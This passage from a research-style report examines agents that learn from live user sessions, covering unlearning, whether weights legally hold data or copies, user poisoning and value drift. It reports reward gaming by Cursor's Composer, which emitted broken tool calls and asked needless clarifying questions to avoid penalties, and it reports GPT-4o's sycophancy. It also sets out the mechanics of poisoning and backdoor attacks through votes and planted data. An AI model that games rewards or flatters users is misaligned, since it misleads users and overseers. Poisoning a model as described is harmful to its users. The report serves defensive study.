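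Earlier defences of this type have a poor record against determined attackers. Lee and colleagues found that sharpness-aware training and representation noising, which adds noise to the signals for unwanted text, both weakened considerably over 500 steps of relearning. Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge from a model protected by representation noising after trying many learning rates and training lengths. The 2026 methods may hold up better, but most of the evidence for them so far comes from the papers that introduce them.

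Deeb and Roger also concede that complete removal may be more than safety requires, since information can be safe if it is hard enough to reach. This argument is reasonable for a model that customers can only query, but weaker for an agent that learns from use, because the company keeps training the weights and so routinely does to them what an outside attacker can't.

### Requests that keep arriving

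A service with many users would get deletion requests every day. *SoK* (2025), a survey, reports that most methods for removing data reduce the model's general ability with each request, often by much more than 3%. If each request removes 3% of the remaining ability, the model keeps 54% of its original ability after 20 requests and 5% after 100.

*FIT to Forget* applied gradient ascent to Llama 3 8B and found that one deletion did little harm, but after 25 consecutive deletions the model's accuracy had dropped sharply on both the deleted and the retained data. Similar requests make this worse. If 50 users of the same product ask for deletion, their chats share the product's vocabulary, and each request makes the same words less probable until the model can hardly use them. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that, at equal levels of forgetting,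 a model lost more ability when a set of data was removed after several others than when the same set was removed from an untouched model. The gap grew with each request. An attacker could exploit this by filing many requests to ruin the model.

Some of the damage comes from poor retain data. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) repeated a MUSE test of four successive unlearning requests, about 0.8 million tokens each, in which earlier methods had made the model much less useful. With a larger and more varied retain set, NPO and a newer method both preserved the model's usefulness well. Four requests are few, but *FIT to Forget* tested up to 300. Its method skips repeated material, chooses a gentler or harsher objective for each request and changes only the most relevant layers. The model still did well on maths and general knowledge tests.

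A company can also combine deletion requests. *ICCU* (2026) processes them in periodic rounds, which reduces the number of edits but makes users wait. The survey suggests going back to the original model each time and unlearning all the data ever deleted in one step. That avoids accumulated damage, but the company has to keep all the data it promised to delete. The method also needs a fixed original model, which an agent that learns from use doesn't have.

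Later deletions can also reverse earlier ones. The retain loss rewards the model for general knowledge, and that can include links to material an earlier request removed. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, address this with geometry. After each deletion, the program records the main directions of the signals that enter each layer when the model reads the deleted text. If the columns of a matrix V hold these directions, each later gradient G for that layer becomes

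G × (I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. The update then has no effect on signals that lie along the recorded directions. If those directions fully capture an example, and the program applies this rule to every change in the weights, the model's output for that example stays exactly the same through any number of later deletions.

In tests on TOFU and another benchmark, Belieni and colleagues found that adding the projection to the same objectives preserved more ability without weakening the forgetting. The exact guarantee holds only under narrow conditions. The program saves only the main directions and does not protect paraphrases of the deleted text, so forgetting can still drift. Each request also leaves fewer directions for later updates to use. For an agent like Composer, the rule would have to cover the updates that teach it new skills as well as the deletions, which Belieni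 and colleagues did not test. The company would also keep a matrix calculated from text that it had agreed to delete.

### Ordinary updates after a deletion

An agent's next update may accidentally restore unlearned knowledge, as a relearning attack does deliberately. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested this by applying NPO or RMU to models, then training them on a harmless task, either solving school maths problems or sorting news stories by topic. The models improved at these tasks, and the unlearned knowledge gradually came back. It returned faster after RMU, even though the RMU models had forgotten more at the start.

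*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) seems to contradict this. In its experiments, training on a few samples related to the deleted data fully restored that data after methods like RMU, but training on unrelated samples did not. The amount of training may explain the difference, since the maths and news tests made repeated passes over whole datasets. Each update to Composer draws on billions of tokens, so even a weak effect per token could add up.

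The sessions that follow a deletion are also usually related to the deleted data. Suppose Anna leaves a company and asks for her data to be deleted. Her former colleagues keep working on the same project, with the same file headers and function names, and training on their sessions is likely to make her text more probable again. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this for knowledge gained by fine-tuning. Unlearning can make the deleted answers less probable but leave intact the structure that produced them. Training on related text can then strengthen that structure, even if the text contains none of the deleted samples. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such failures to syntax. If that is right, sessions from strangers who phrase their requests as Anna did could also revive her data.

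Further training can bring back forgotten data even when nobody tried to delete it. Borkar and colleagues found that email addresses a model had forgotten became extractable again after it was trained on similar names. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, deliberately constructed, in which a model revealed its whole forget set after a single harmless update.

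No one knows how much deleted data an agent in service would relearn. The experiments above removed text that models had learned by predicting it, while Composer learns from rewards, and no published test follows a deletion through months of live updates. Such a test would apply the same later updates to two models, one that had unlearned the data and one that never had it. If Anna's server address returned only in the model that had unlearned it, it would have come from her old data, but if it returned in both, they would have learned it from her colleagues.

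The company could run this test without keeping anyone's deleted text by using canaries, which are made-up users planted among the real ones. It can delete some of them with its normal procedure and check after every update whether the model reveals their secrets again. It can also use approximate unlearning to suppress a real user's data within hours, then leave the data out of the next full retraining. The suppression only has to last the months until that retraining, though each new checkpoint has to be checked again.

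## Whether the law treats weights as holding personal data or copies

How much a company must do to remove a user's data depends partly on whether the law treats the weights as storing that data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds about them, have errors corrected and, under certain conditions, have the data erased. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If the weights contain such information, these rights apply to every copy of them, including archived checkpoints. Otherwise, the company can delete the chats and training files and leave the model unchanged.

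Copyright law raises a similar question, because a model that can reproduce a protected text may contain an unlicensed copy of it. Regulators and courts have disagreed on both questions, and none of their decisions involved a model that its company updates from user chats every few hours.

### The case that weights hold no personal data

The best-known argument against treating weights as personal data comes from *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner. A model splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and according to the Commissioner, its weights record only how such tokens relate to one another. In some contexts, for example, "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would form *Mühe*, the German word for effort. The Commissioner argues that this is information about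 language rather than about anyone called Mia Müller.

The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each relates to a particular person. The Commissioner found no such link in tokens or the relationships between them, and concluded that storing a language model involves no processing of personal data. On this view, people could demand access, correction or erasure only for the system's inputs and outputs. Training on personal data without a legal basis would still break the law, but using the finished model would not.

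The argument about tokens is weak, since an ordinary database also stores a name as a series of numbers. A model also predicts each token from all the preceding text, so training can make a particular phone number almost certain to follow a particular person's name. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model that has memorized personal data could itself be personal data under the GDPR. It notes that Denmark's regulator sided with Hamburg. The regulator had compared a model to a statistical report, but that comparison fits only the general patterns a model learns, not an email address it reproduces exactly.

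Hamburg's stronger argument rests on the rule that information counts as personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate time or cost. Extraction attacks require expertise and may be illegal in Germany, and the attacker needs the training data to confirm the result. The Commissioner also pointed out that the $200 cost of Nasr and colleagues' attack on ChatGPT covered only the queries, not the researchers' time and skill or the work of checking the results.

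This point is reasonable for an outsider who attacks a model trained on web pages, but less convincing for a company that trains on its own users' chats. The company has the weights and, at least for a while, the logs to check them against, and the legal test counts the company's own means as well as an attacker's. The Commissioner also acknowledged that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data, and updating a model on user sessions closely resembles fine-tuning.

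### A test based on the likelihood of extraction

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected a blanket answer five months later in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It found that a model's parameters can still contain "absorbed" personal data even if the developer never meant the model to reveal that data. A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that somebody extracts their personal data directly from the weights, and that somebody obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

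Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They also have to consider people who might gain access to the model without permission. A public model may therefore need tougher tests than one that only employees can use. If the company's documents don't show that its measures worked, the regulator can find that it has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

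The requirement covers every person, so a good average score on a membership inference test is not enough. An output filter reduces the risk from queries but not from someone who has the weights. The EDPB also warned that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

A model designed to supply personal data from its training can't be anonymous. One of the EDPB's examples is a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. The same reasoning would cover the adapters that Dennis and colleagues trained to remember one user's facts.

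Shared weights such as Composer's are a harder case. In *Language models with and without personal data*, the Swiss law firm VISCHER treats the prompt as the key to identifying someone, so whether the weights hold personal data depends on how likely people are to use that prompt in a given application. In a coding agent, an ordinary file header could lead the model to output a memorized address, without any attack. But the risk might be insignificant if the agent learns mainly from rewards and each update combines sessions from many users. A regulator would need the company's own measurements to decide.

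In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR on the assumption that models can contain personal data. A company that finds sensitive data, such as health information, in a model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company could instead stop the data from appearing in outputs or otherwise reaching anyone else. The change would therefore let a company suppress data that it can't reliably remove from trained weights.

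### Data rights in a five-hour cycle

The EDPB's opinion divides a model's life into development, before release, and deployment. In Cursor's loop the two overlap, since each deployed checkpoint produces training data for the next. Even if one checkpoint is found to be anonymous, its successors may not be, because later training can make old addresses extractable. A regulator would probably have to judge the whole update process, including the company's tests of each new version and any use of differential privacy.

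The EDPB's list of voluntary safeguards includes a reasonable delay between collecting data and training on them, to give people time to object or ask for deletion. A five-hour cycle leaves almost no time for this. The GDPR normally gives a company a month to answer a request, but an answer about the weights could be out of date within hours.

Access requests would be as difficult to meet as erasure requests. The company can search its logs for a user's name, but it can't search the weights that way. It could prompt the current checkpoint with text from the user's sessions and report the output, though this would miss anything the prompts didn't trigger. No regulator has said in these documents whether such a search would be enough.

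Hamburg's position would remove most of these problems, but companies would still have duties when they train a model. The Commissioner requires any organisation that fine-tunes a model on personal data to have a legal basis and to be able to honour people's rights. If a user validly objected, the company would still have to keep that user's chats out of the next update.

### Whether weights contain a copy

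Two courts reached opposite results in copyright cases a week apart in November 2025. In one case, GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI did not dispute training on them. GEMA's lawyers turned off web search, asked the chatbot simple questions such as what a song's lyrics were, and received recognizable versions.

In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I, a regional court in Munich, ruled for GEMA that a language model's weights contained copies of song lyrics. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex for the model's output to match them by coincidence. German law treats any physical fixation of a work as a copy if people can perceive the work from it, even if they need a device to do so. An MP3 file is a copy although it discards part of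 the sound, and a JPEG file can be a copy even when it scatters the information about an image across the file. By the same logic, the court did not require GEMA to find a separate record of each song in the weights.

OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs, and to show this it gave the chatbot 13 small puzzles whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court found this very different from GEMA's simple questions. It also rejected OpenAI's defence that EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. In its view, the exception covers copies made to assemble the training data but not copies that remain in the weights.

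The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Smith (2025), the High Court judge, rejected this, finding that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). She accepted that something intangible can infringe, but only if it contains a copy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*).

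The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court found that the weights could reproduce particular lyrics, while Smith found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's works. An English court might still find a copy in a model that had demonstrably memorized a text.

Both cases went to appeal. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy, and Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge gave permission to appeal because the point could have far-reaching effects on AI models and other software. Getty's appeal was pending in May 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*), and OpenAI's was pending in June (Hogan Lovells).

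The Munich court repeated its view in a July 2026 ruling in a case against the music generator Suno. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, GEMA entered identical prompts between 4 and 176 times, depending on the song. Suno objected that its weights held only learned patterns and that GEMA had narrowed the prompts to get a match. The court disagreed because the prompts gave the lyrics, title and style but no melody or rhythm, so it accepted the evidence from repeated sampling. This ruling is not final either.

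Legal scholars also disagree. Förster (2026) cites one German scholar who largely accepts the Munich court's reasoning about copies in weights and another who rejects it. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that training encodes statistical patterns and doesn't reproduce works.

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for the whole EU, but it may not do so in its first case on generative AI, which a Hungarian publisher brought against Google. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the Court's adviser recommended in November that it decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He did conclude that training in general involves acts of reproduction. The questions he considered relevant concern articles that Google's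 chatbot retrieves from the web while answering, which are in its context, not its weights.

### User code in short-lived checkpoints

Computer code can be protected by copyright, so these rulings matter for coding agents. A user who accepts a provider's terms may let the provider train on code the user owns, but can't give permission for code that belongs to an employer or a customer. If the model later reproduced a long, distinctive part of that code in response to a simple request, the checkpoint would be a copy under the Munich court's reasoning. An access key or server address would hardly qualify for copyright protection, however private it is.

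Replacing the checkpoint a few hours later would not help the company, because LG München I held that it doesn't matter how long a copy exists. The court cited an earlier ruling that protection can extend even to fleeting fragments in a satellite decoder's memory. Each later checkpoint that could still reproduce the code would also contain a copy. But the owner would find the copying hard to prove. OpenAI admitted training on the lyrics, whereas the owner of private code usually can't see whether an update included it.

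Where the weights are located also matters. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability's weights enter the UK only when people download the model, while the web version runs on servers abroad. A company that hosts a constantly changing agent outside the UK might therefore avoid a claim like Getty's, even if Getty wins its appeal. But in Suno's case, the Munich court's order also forbids copying the songs in the United States to train a music model (LG München I, 2026).

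### Orders to delete the model

US regulators have ordered companies to delete models without first deciding whether the weights contain anyone's data. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos after people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data it had illegally collected from children.

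This remedy is based on how the company made the model, so nobody has to extract a photo or a chat from the weights to justify it. But these were settlements with individual companies over specific violations, and neither produced a court ruling that weights store personal data.

European regulators can also order a company to erase a model. The EDPB presents this as an option when erasing part of the dataset is impossible. Regulators must consider whether erasing the model is proportionate, including whether retraining would solve the problem. If the company can show that the model is anonymous, unlawful training should not make later use of the model unlawful, though regulators can still act against the training itself.

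An order like Everalbum's would be especially burdensome for a company that updates one model continuously, because every version released after the first improper use of data derives partly from those data. If the order covered all of these versions, the company would have to return to an earlier checkpoint or replay the later updates without the improperly used data. If it instead trained a separate adapter for each user or organisation, it might have to delete only the adapters trained on those data.

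## How users can poison a model that learns from them

If a service trains on its users' prompts and reactions, anyone with an account can change the weights that everyone else uses. Poisoning means supplying training data or feedback chosen to change the model in a way its developer doesn't want. An attacker can do this through the service's ordinary functions, without breaking into anything.

### Tay

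The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. The same day, Tay began posting racist and sexist messages and denied the Holocaust. Ingram (2016) called Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning and quoted Microsoft's explanation: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized two days after the launch.

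According to Statt in *Microsoft apologizes for ‘offensive and hurtful tweets’ from its AI bot*, Lee blamed a flaw that some users had exploited, but did not explain it in detail. Most observers believed that users of the message board 4chan had misused a function that made Tay repeat what they typed. Repeating a sentence does not change a model's weights, so Tay is little help in understanding how feedback changes a model, though it does show how quickly people will attack a public chatbot.

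### Teaching a false answer with votes

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the action a, which is the text that training reinforces. The user supplies the situation s through the prompt and the reward R through a vote or an accepted suggestion. Votes seem fairly safe because a user can only reward or penalize what the model produces, and each person's votes are a tiny share of the total.

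Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, a study led from MIT, tested whether an attacker with only prompts and votes could still teach a model something false. Suppose the model gives a false answer with probability q, and the attacker rewards it with +1 and the true answer with −1. Averaged over both answers, the policy gradient pushes the model towards the false answer with a strength of

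q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

where the first term comes from rewarding the false answer and the second from penalizing the true one. If q is 0.01, the push is about 0.02. If q is 0.5, it is 0.5, or 25 times as strong. An attacker therefore wants a prompt that makes the two answers about equally likely. Hillel and colleagues found that such prompts are easy to write. GPT-5 gave the planted answer in 43% of samples, and two models with 7 billion weights gave it in 47% and 68%.

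The attack works only if the contrived prompt and ordinary questions need similar changes to the weights, so that what the model learns from the prompt carries over to the questions. Adding the ordinary question to the contrived prompt makes the two more alike, and doing so made the attack more effective in the experiments.

For the main tests, Hillel and colleagues trained adapters for Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned. They used KTO, a method that makes upvoted answers more probable and downvoted ones less probable. To find an upper limit, they first assumed an attacker who could write training examples directly. They then limited the attacker to prompts and votes.

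| Attacker's aim | Attacker's access | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | Training data | 97% | 93% |
| Facts about invented things | Prompts and votes | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Usual answer returned |
| Fake financial news | Prompts and votes | 80.7%, up from 34% | Usual answer returned |
| Insecure code | Prompts and votes | 53% | 60% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. When the attacker had direct access, the model's score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. The vote-only attacks did no noticeable damage either, so a company that tested only for lost ability would have released these models.

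Votes had much more effect on which of two answers the model picked than on its open-ended answers. For invented facts and fake news, the model went back to its usual open-ended answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time.

Insecure code was the exception. The 53% in multiple choice is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but in open-ended tasks, 60% of the model's programs skipped the check that confirms a server's identity. Hillel and colleagues suggest that reinforcing something the model has already learned to do is easier than replacing a fact it knows. An attacker would therefore probably find it easier to teach a coding agent a bad habit than a false fact.

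The size of the effect also depends on the training method. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the effect on invented facts was 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. This is far smaller than the main result, though Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. They built the voting records themselves and took the honest votes from a public dataset, so the tests don't include any safeguards a real service might have.

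The most worrying result is that the model still picked the false answer 73% of the time when 100 poisoned votes on fake news were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push in the same direction, while ordinary votes on other subjects do little to oppose them. But 100 poisoned votes would be a much smaller share of the data in a real product. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and 100 of those would be less than one in four million.

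### Whether a fixed number is enough

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested dilution on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

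One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. These results suggest that an attack needs a roughly constant number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the data. Larger models would then be no harder to poison, and their larger training sets would give attackers more places to plant documents.

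Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only if a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

These tests make it more plausible that a small number of users could plant a backdoor through feedback, but the attacker in them wrote the model's answers as well as the prompts. An attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the answers can't reward the unwanted behaviour until the model produces it. They can put a trigger in a prompt, but a model will rarely respond with something as strange as several hundred random tokens.

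Batch size may matter too. In the fine-tuning tests, each training step used 32 examples, so extra clean data added more steps without reducing any poisoned example's effect on its own step. In Cursor's much larger batches, each session has a smaller effect on the average gradient. Souly and colleagues also found that putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made them less effective, perhaps because the model needs several separate steps to learn the behaviour. An attacker on a service with large batches might therefore have to spread poisoned sessions over many updates, but none of these experiments tested this.

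Other attacks depend on the poisoned share of the data. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned 3% of a preference dataset to make 22 models mention certain companies or political topics after a trigger. On average, the target's mention rate rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable one. The effect grew with the poisoned share, and larger models were not reliably safer. The share may matter for some attacks and not others because clean data doesn't counteract a rare trigger, whereas ordinary examples constantly pull a broader preference back to normal.

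In RLHF, the reward model, which predicts people's ratings, can amplify the effect of a small amount of poisoned data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added poisoned comparisons, equal to 1% to 5% of the data, to two datasets to make a model with 11 billion weights praise or criticize a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They also added the poisoned answers to the text used for initial fine-tuning. After the model had trained for three rounds on its own highest-scoring answers, the attack had worked in 18 of 24 cases. In 10 of the 12 cases where the aim was praise, nearly every answer mentioned the target favourably, even when the question was unrelated.

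Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably succeed only if the language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. This fits the results on insecure code, since votes mostly strengthen what a model already does. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that an earlier attack on a reward model needed a possibly impractical amount of poisoned data.

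### Poison that makes a model reveal other people's data

An attacker can also use poisoned training data to find out what other users wrote. Suppose the attacker knows that a colleague's notes contain the words "the side door code is" but doesn't know the code. The attacker adds many texts in which those words are followed by a string of zeros. Training on these texts makes the model assign a high probability to the zeros and a tiny probability to every other code. If the colleague's note is also in the training data, the true code becomes slightly more probable than the other nonzero codes, and the poisoning makes that difference easier to detect.

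*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri et al., 2022) tested this with six-digit secrets on small versions of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. With or without poisoning, the attacker compared the model with others trained without the secret. Adding 64 poisoned passages raised the average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2 bits. When the attacker also chose hard-to-predict text to precede the secret, exposure reached 11.4 bits. For half of the secrets, the attacker then needed fewer than 230 guesses, compared with 9,018 without poisoning. In practice, an attacker could choose that text by supplying a template that other people fill in with their secrets.

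Poisoning particularly endangers people whose data would otherwise be safe. In tests with an image classifier, Tramèr and colleagues planted mislabelled copies of a picture so that the correctly labelled original would have an unusually large effect on the model. With eight copies, membership inference identified 59% of training pictures, up from 7%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With four copies, it identified 43% of the pictures that had been hardest to identify, up from 0.1%. A privacy test with ordinary canaries may therefore underestimate what an attacker could learn after poisoning the next update.

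*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo et al., 2024) showed that the attacker doesn't need to know the words before a secret. In this attack, called neural phishing, the attacker plants ordinary-looking sentences that end in invented private numbers. Training on them teaches the model to memorize such numbers, and it later memorizes a real one. In the main tests, a model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on the planted sentences and then on Enron emails that included a 12-digit secret once or twice.

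After an attacker planted 50 randomly chosen sentences, the model revealed the whole secret in 10% of tests. It never did so without poisoning. The rate was as high as 80% if the secret appeared twice and the attacker could guess what kind of text would surround it, such as a short biography. Larger models revealed more. Removing duplicates from the training data didn't help, because the attacker could make every planted sentence different.

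Panda and colleagues mostly assumed that the attacker could query the model after every training step, which favours the attack. A service that releases a new version every few hours comes closer to this assumption than one that releases a new model each year. Panda and colleagues name training on unfiltered ChatGPT conversations as one way an attacker's examples could enter the training data. Planted examples also helped the attacker in Furukawa and Oprea's experiment with user-contributed questions.

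All three studies trained models to predict text that the attacker had written. Voting in reinforcement learning doesn't let an attacker write the text that a model learns to predict, and in Tan and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning stored none of the random secrets. The danger is therefore greatest for services that fine-tune on whole conversations, although an attacker might still use votes to increase the exposure of names and code that the agent often writes.

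### Limits on each user's influence

User-level differential privacy limits how much any one account can change the weights. If training would produce a harmful behaviour 1% of the time without the attacker, an attacker with one account can raise this to at most 2.7% at an ε of 1, ignoring δ. The limit holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

The differential privacy guarantee weakens quickly when the attacker has several accounts. With ten accounts, the combined ε is 10, which allows an outcome to become up to 22,000 times as likely, so the guarantee gives no useful protection. The company also has to limit how easily one person can open accounts and how often each account can take part in training.

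Tramèr and colleagues tested a simpler cap, on the loss from each training example. A moderate cap greatly weakened the attack on chosen pictures, and planting more than one copy then made the attack less effective. The moderate cap had no effect on a different attack, in which the attacker controlled half of the training data and gave all of that half the same label. A much stricter cap reduced the success of ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but poisoning could still triple it. The stricter cap also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

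### Filters and agreement between users

Filters screen data for suspicious examples before training. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Phantom Transfer* with an attack designed to produce no suspicious examples. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then removed every answer that hinted at the target. Other models, including GPT-4.1, still came to favour the target after training on the remaining answers, although the strength of the effect varied widely.

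None of 11 defences applied to the training data reliably stopped this attack. In one test, a model filtered the examples using an exact description of how the attack worked and what it was promoting. In another, a model rewrote every answer. The same kinds of filters did stop older, cruder attacks, so they are still worth using. Draganov and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker who, by default, wrote all the answers in the training set, and the attack weakened as the poisoned share fell. Someone who can only vote on answers could hardly control that much of the training data.

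The prompts in Hillel and colleagues' attack were more unusual, so a filter might catch them. But several wordings worked, and an attacker could keep changing them. Votes are also hard to judge, because harmful ones can come from people who aren't trying to poison the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real conversation in which a user praised answers that broke the model's safety rules.

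Using another model to reject doubtful feedback also has a drawback, because that model could discard the corrections a company most wants to learn from. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) gave models feedback that helped them correct their answers, but model judges often preferred a worse answer to the corrected one.

The company could instead wait until many unrelated users have rewarded the same behaviour. One person casting 200 votes from a single account would then have little effect, but someone with many accounts could fake agreement. The rule would also make the agent slow to learn from people who use rare languages or tools. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which an attacker reverses votes. Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker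 who also chooses the prompts, and they tested no defence.

A reward that users can't influence is another check on poisoning. When Baumgärtner and colleagues let a clean reward model choose among a poisoned model's answers, it rarely picked those that mentioned the target until most of the answers did. They recommend training the reward model and the language model on data from separate sources. A coding company could similarly combine users' reactions with automatic security tests, so that insecure code would not earn a reward just because users accepted it. However, Baumgärtner and colleagues tested a fixed attack that wasn't designed to get past the clean reward model.

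### Delay and rollback

Waiting longer than Cursor's five hours before training would give a company time to spot groups of new accounts that vote alike and exclude their data. The delay doesn't help if the poisoned sessions look normal. If poison does get into training, its effects can last. In some of Panda and colleagues' tests, the model still memorized secrets thousands of steps after it was trained on the planted sentences.

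If the company discovers an attack after training, it can remove the attacker's sessions as it would for a deletion request, by going back to an earlier checkpoint and replaying the later updates without those sessions. As with a deletion, the removed sessions can still influence the model through other users' sessions. If honest users accepted insecure code that the agent had learned to write from the attacker, replaying their sessions still reinforces the habit.

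Continuing to train on clean data is easier, and Souly and colleagues found that it gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. How fast the backdoor faded depended on how they had planted it, in ways they couldn't predict. A company would also need to know the trigger to check whether the backdoor was gone, because the poisoned model behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

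## How learning from users can change an agent's values

Value drift is a gradual change, through updates, in what an agent pursues or refuses. Unlike poisoning, it can make an agent's behaviour worse even when every user is honest, and each update can look harmless. Suppose an unwanted habit shows up in 1 of 10,000 answers and each update raises its odds by 1%. Nobody would notice the effect of one update, but after about 926 updates the habit would show up in half of all answers. A company that updates its model every five hours would reach that point in a little over six months.

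Companies have reported that faulty rewards caused drift in products people use. The evidence that later training weakens refusals, or that narrow training has broad effects, comes mostly from experiments. The idea that an agent might revise its goals by reasoning about them, and pass the revised goals on to other copies, is still a prediction.

### Rewards that miss what users want

Some of Composer's tool calls are malformed and fail. Cursor at first discarded these examples from the training data. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a broken call never earned a negative reward.

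This happens because discarding an example has the same effect in the policy gradient formula as giving it a reward of 0. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. An attempt that succeeds with probability p then earns 2p − 1 on average, which is below zero whenever p is under 50%. A broken call is discarded and so counts as 0, which is better than the average for trying. For the same reason, Cursor's Tab model learns to show nothing when users would probably reject a suggestion, but Cursor wanted that behaviour. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by counting broken calls as failures.

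Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward was based on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never came to favour editing again, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. In both episodes, training taught the agent to avoid hard tasks.

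Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes such tricks more likely, since a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects feedback and turns it into rewards. But they argue that live training also makes the tricks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while users who need working code complain, which alerts the company to the problem. Training on simulated tasks doesn't prevent the tricks either. Cursor found that Composer 2.5 gamed some of its synthetic tasks.

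This reply works for faults that annoy people. But it assumes that the reward "truly captures what users want", and users rarely complain about behaviour they enjoy, even when it is a fault.

OpenAI ran into that problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It describes the ratings as a likely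 amplifier of the sycophancy, not its only cause.

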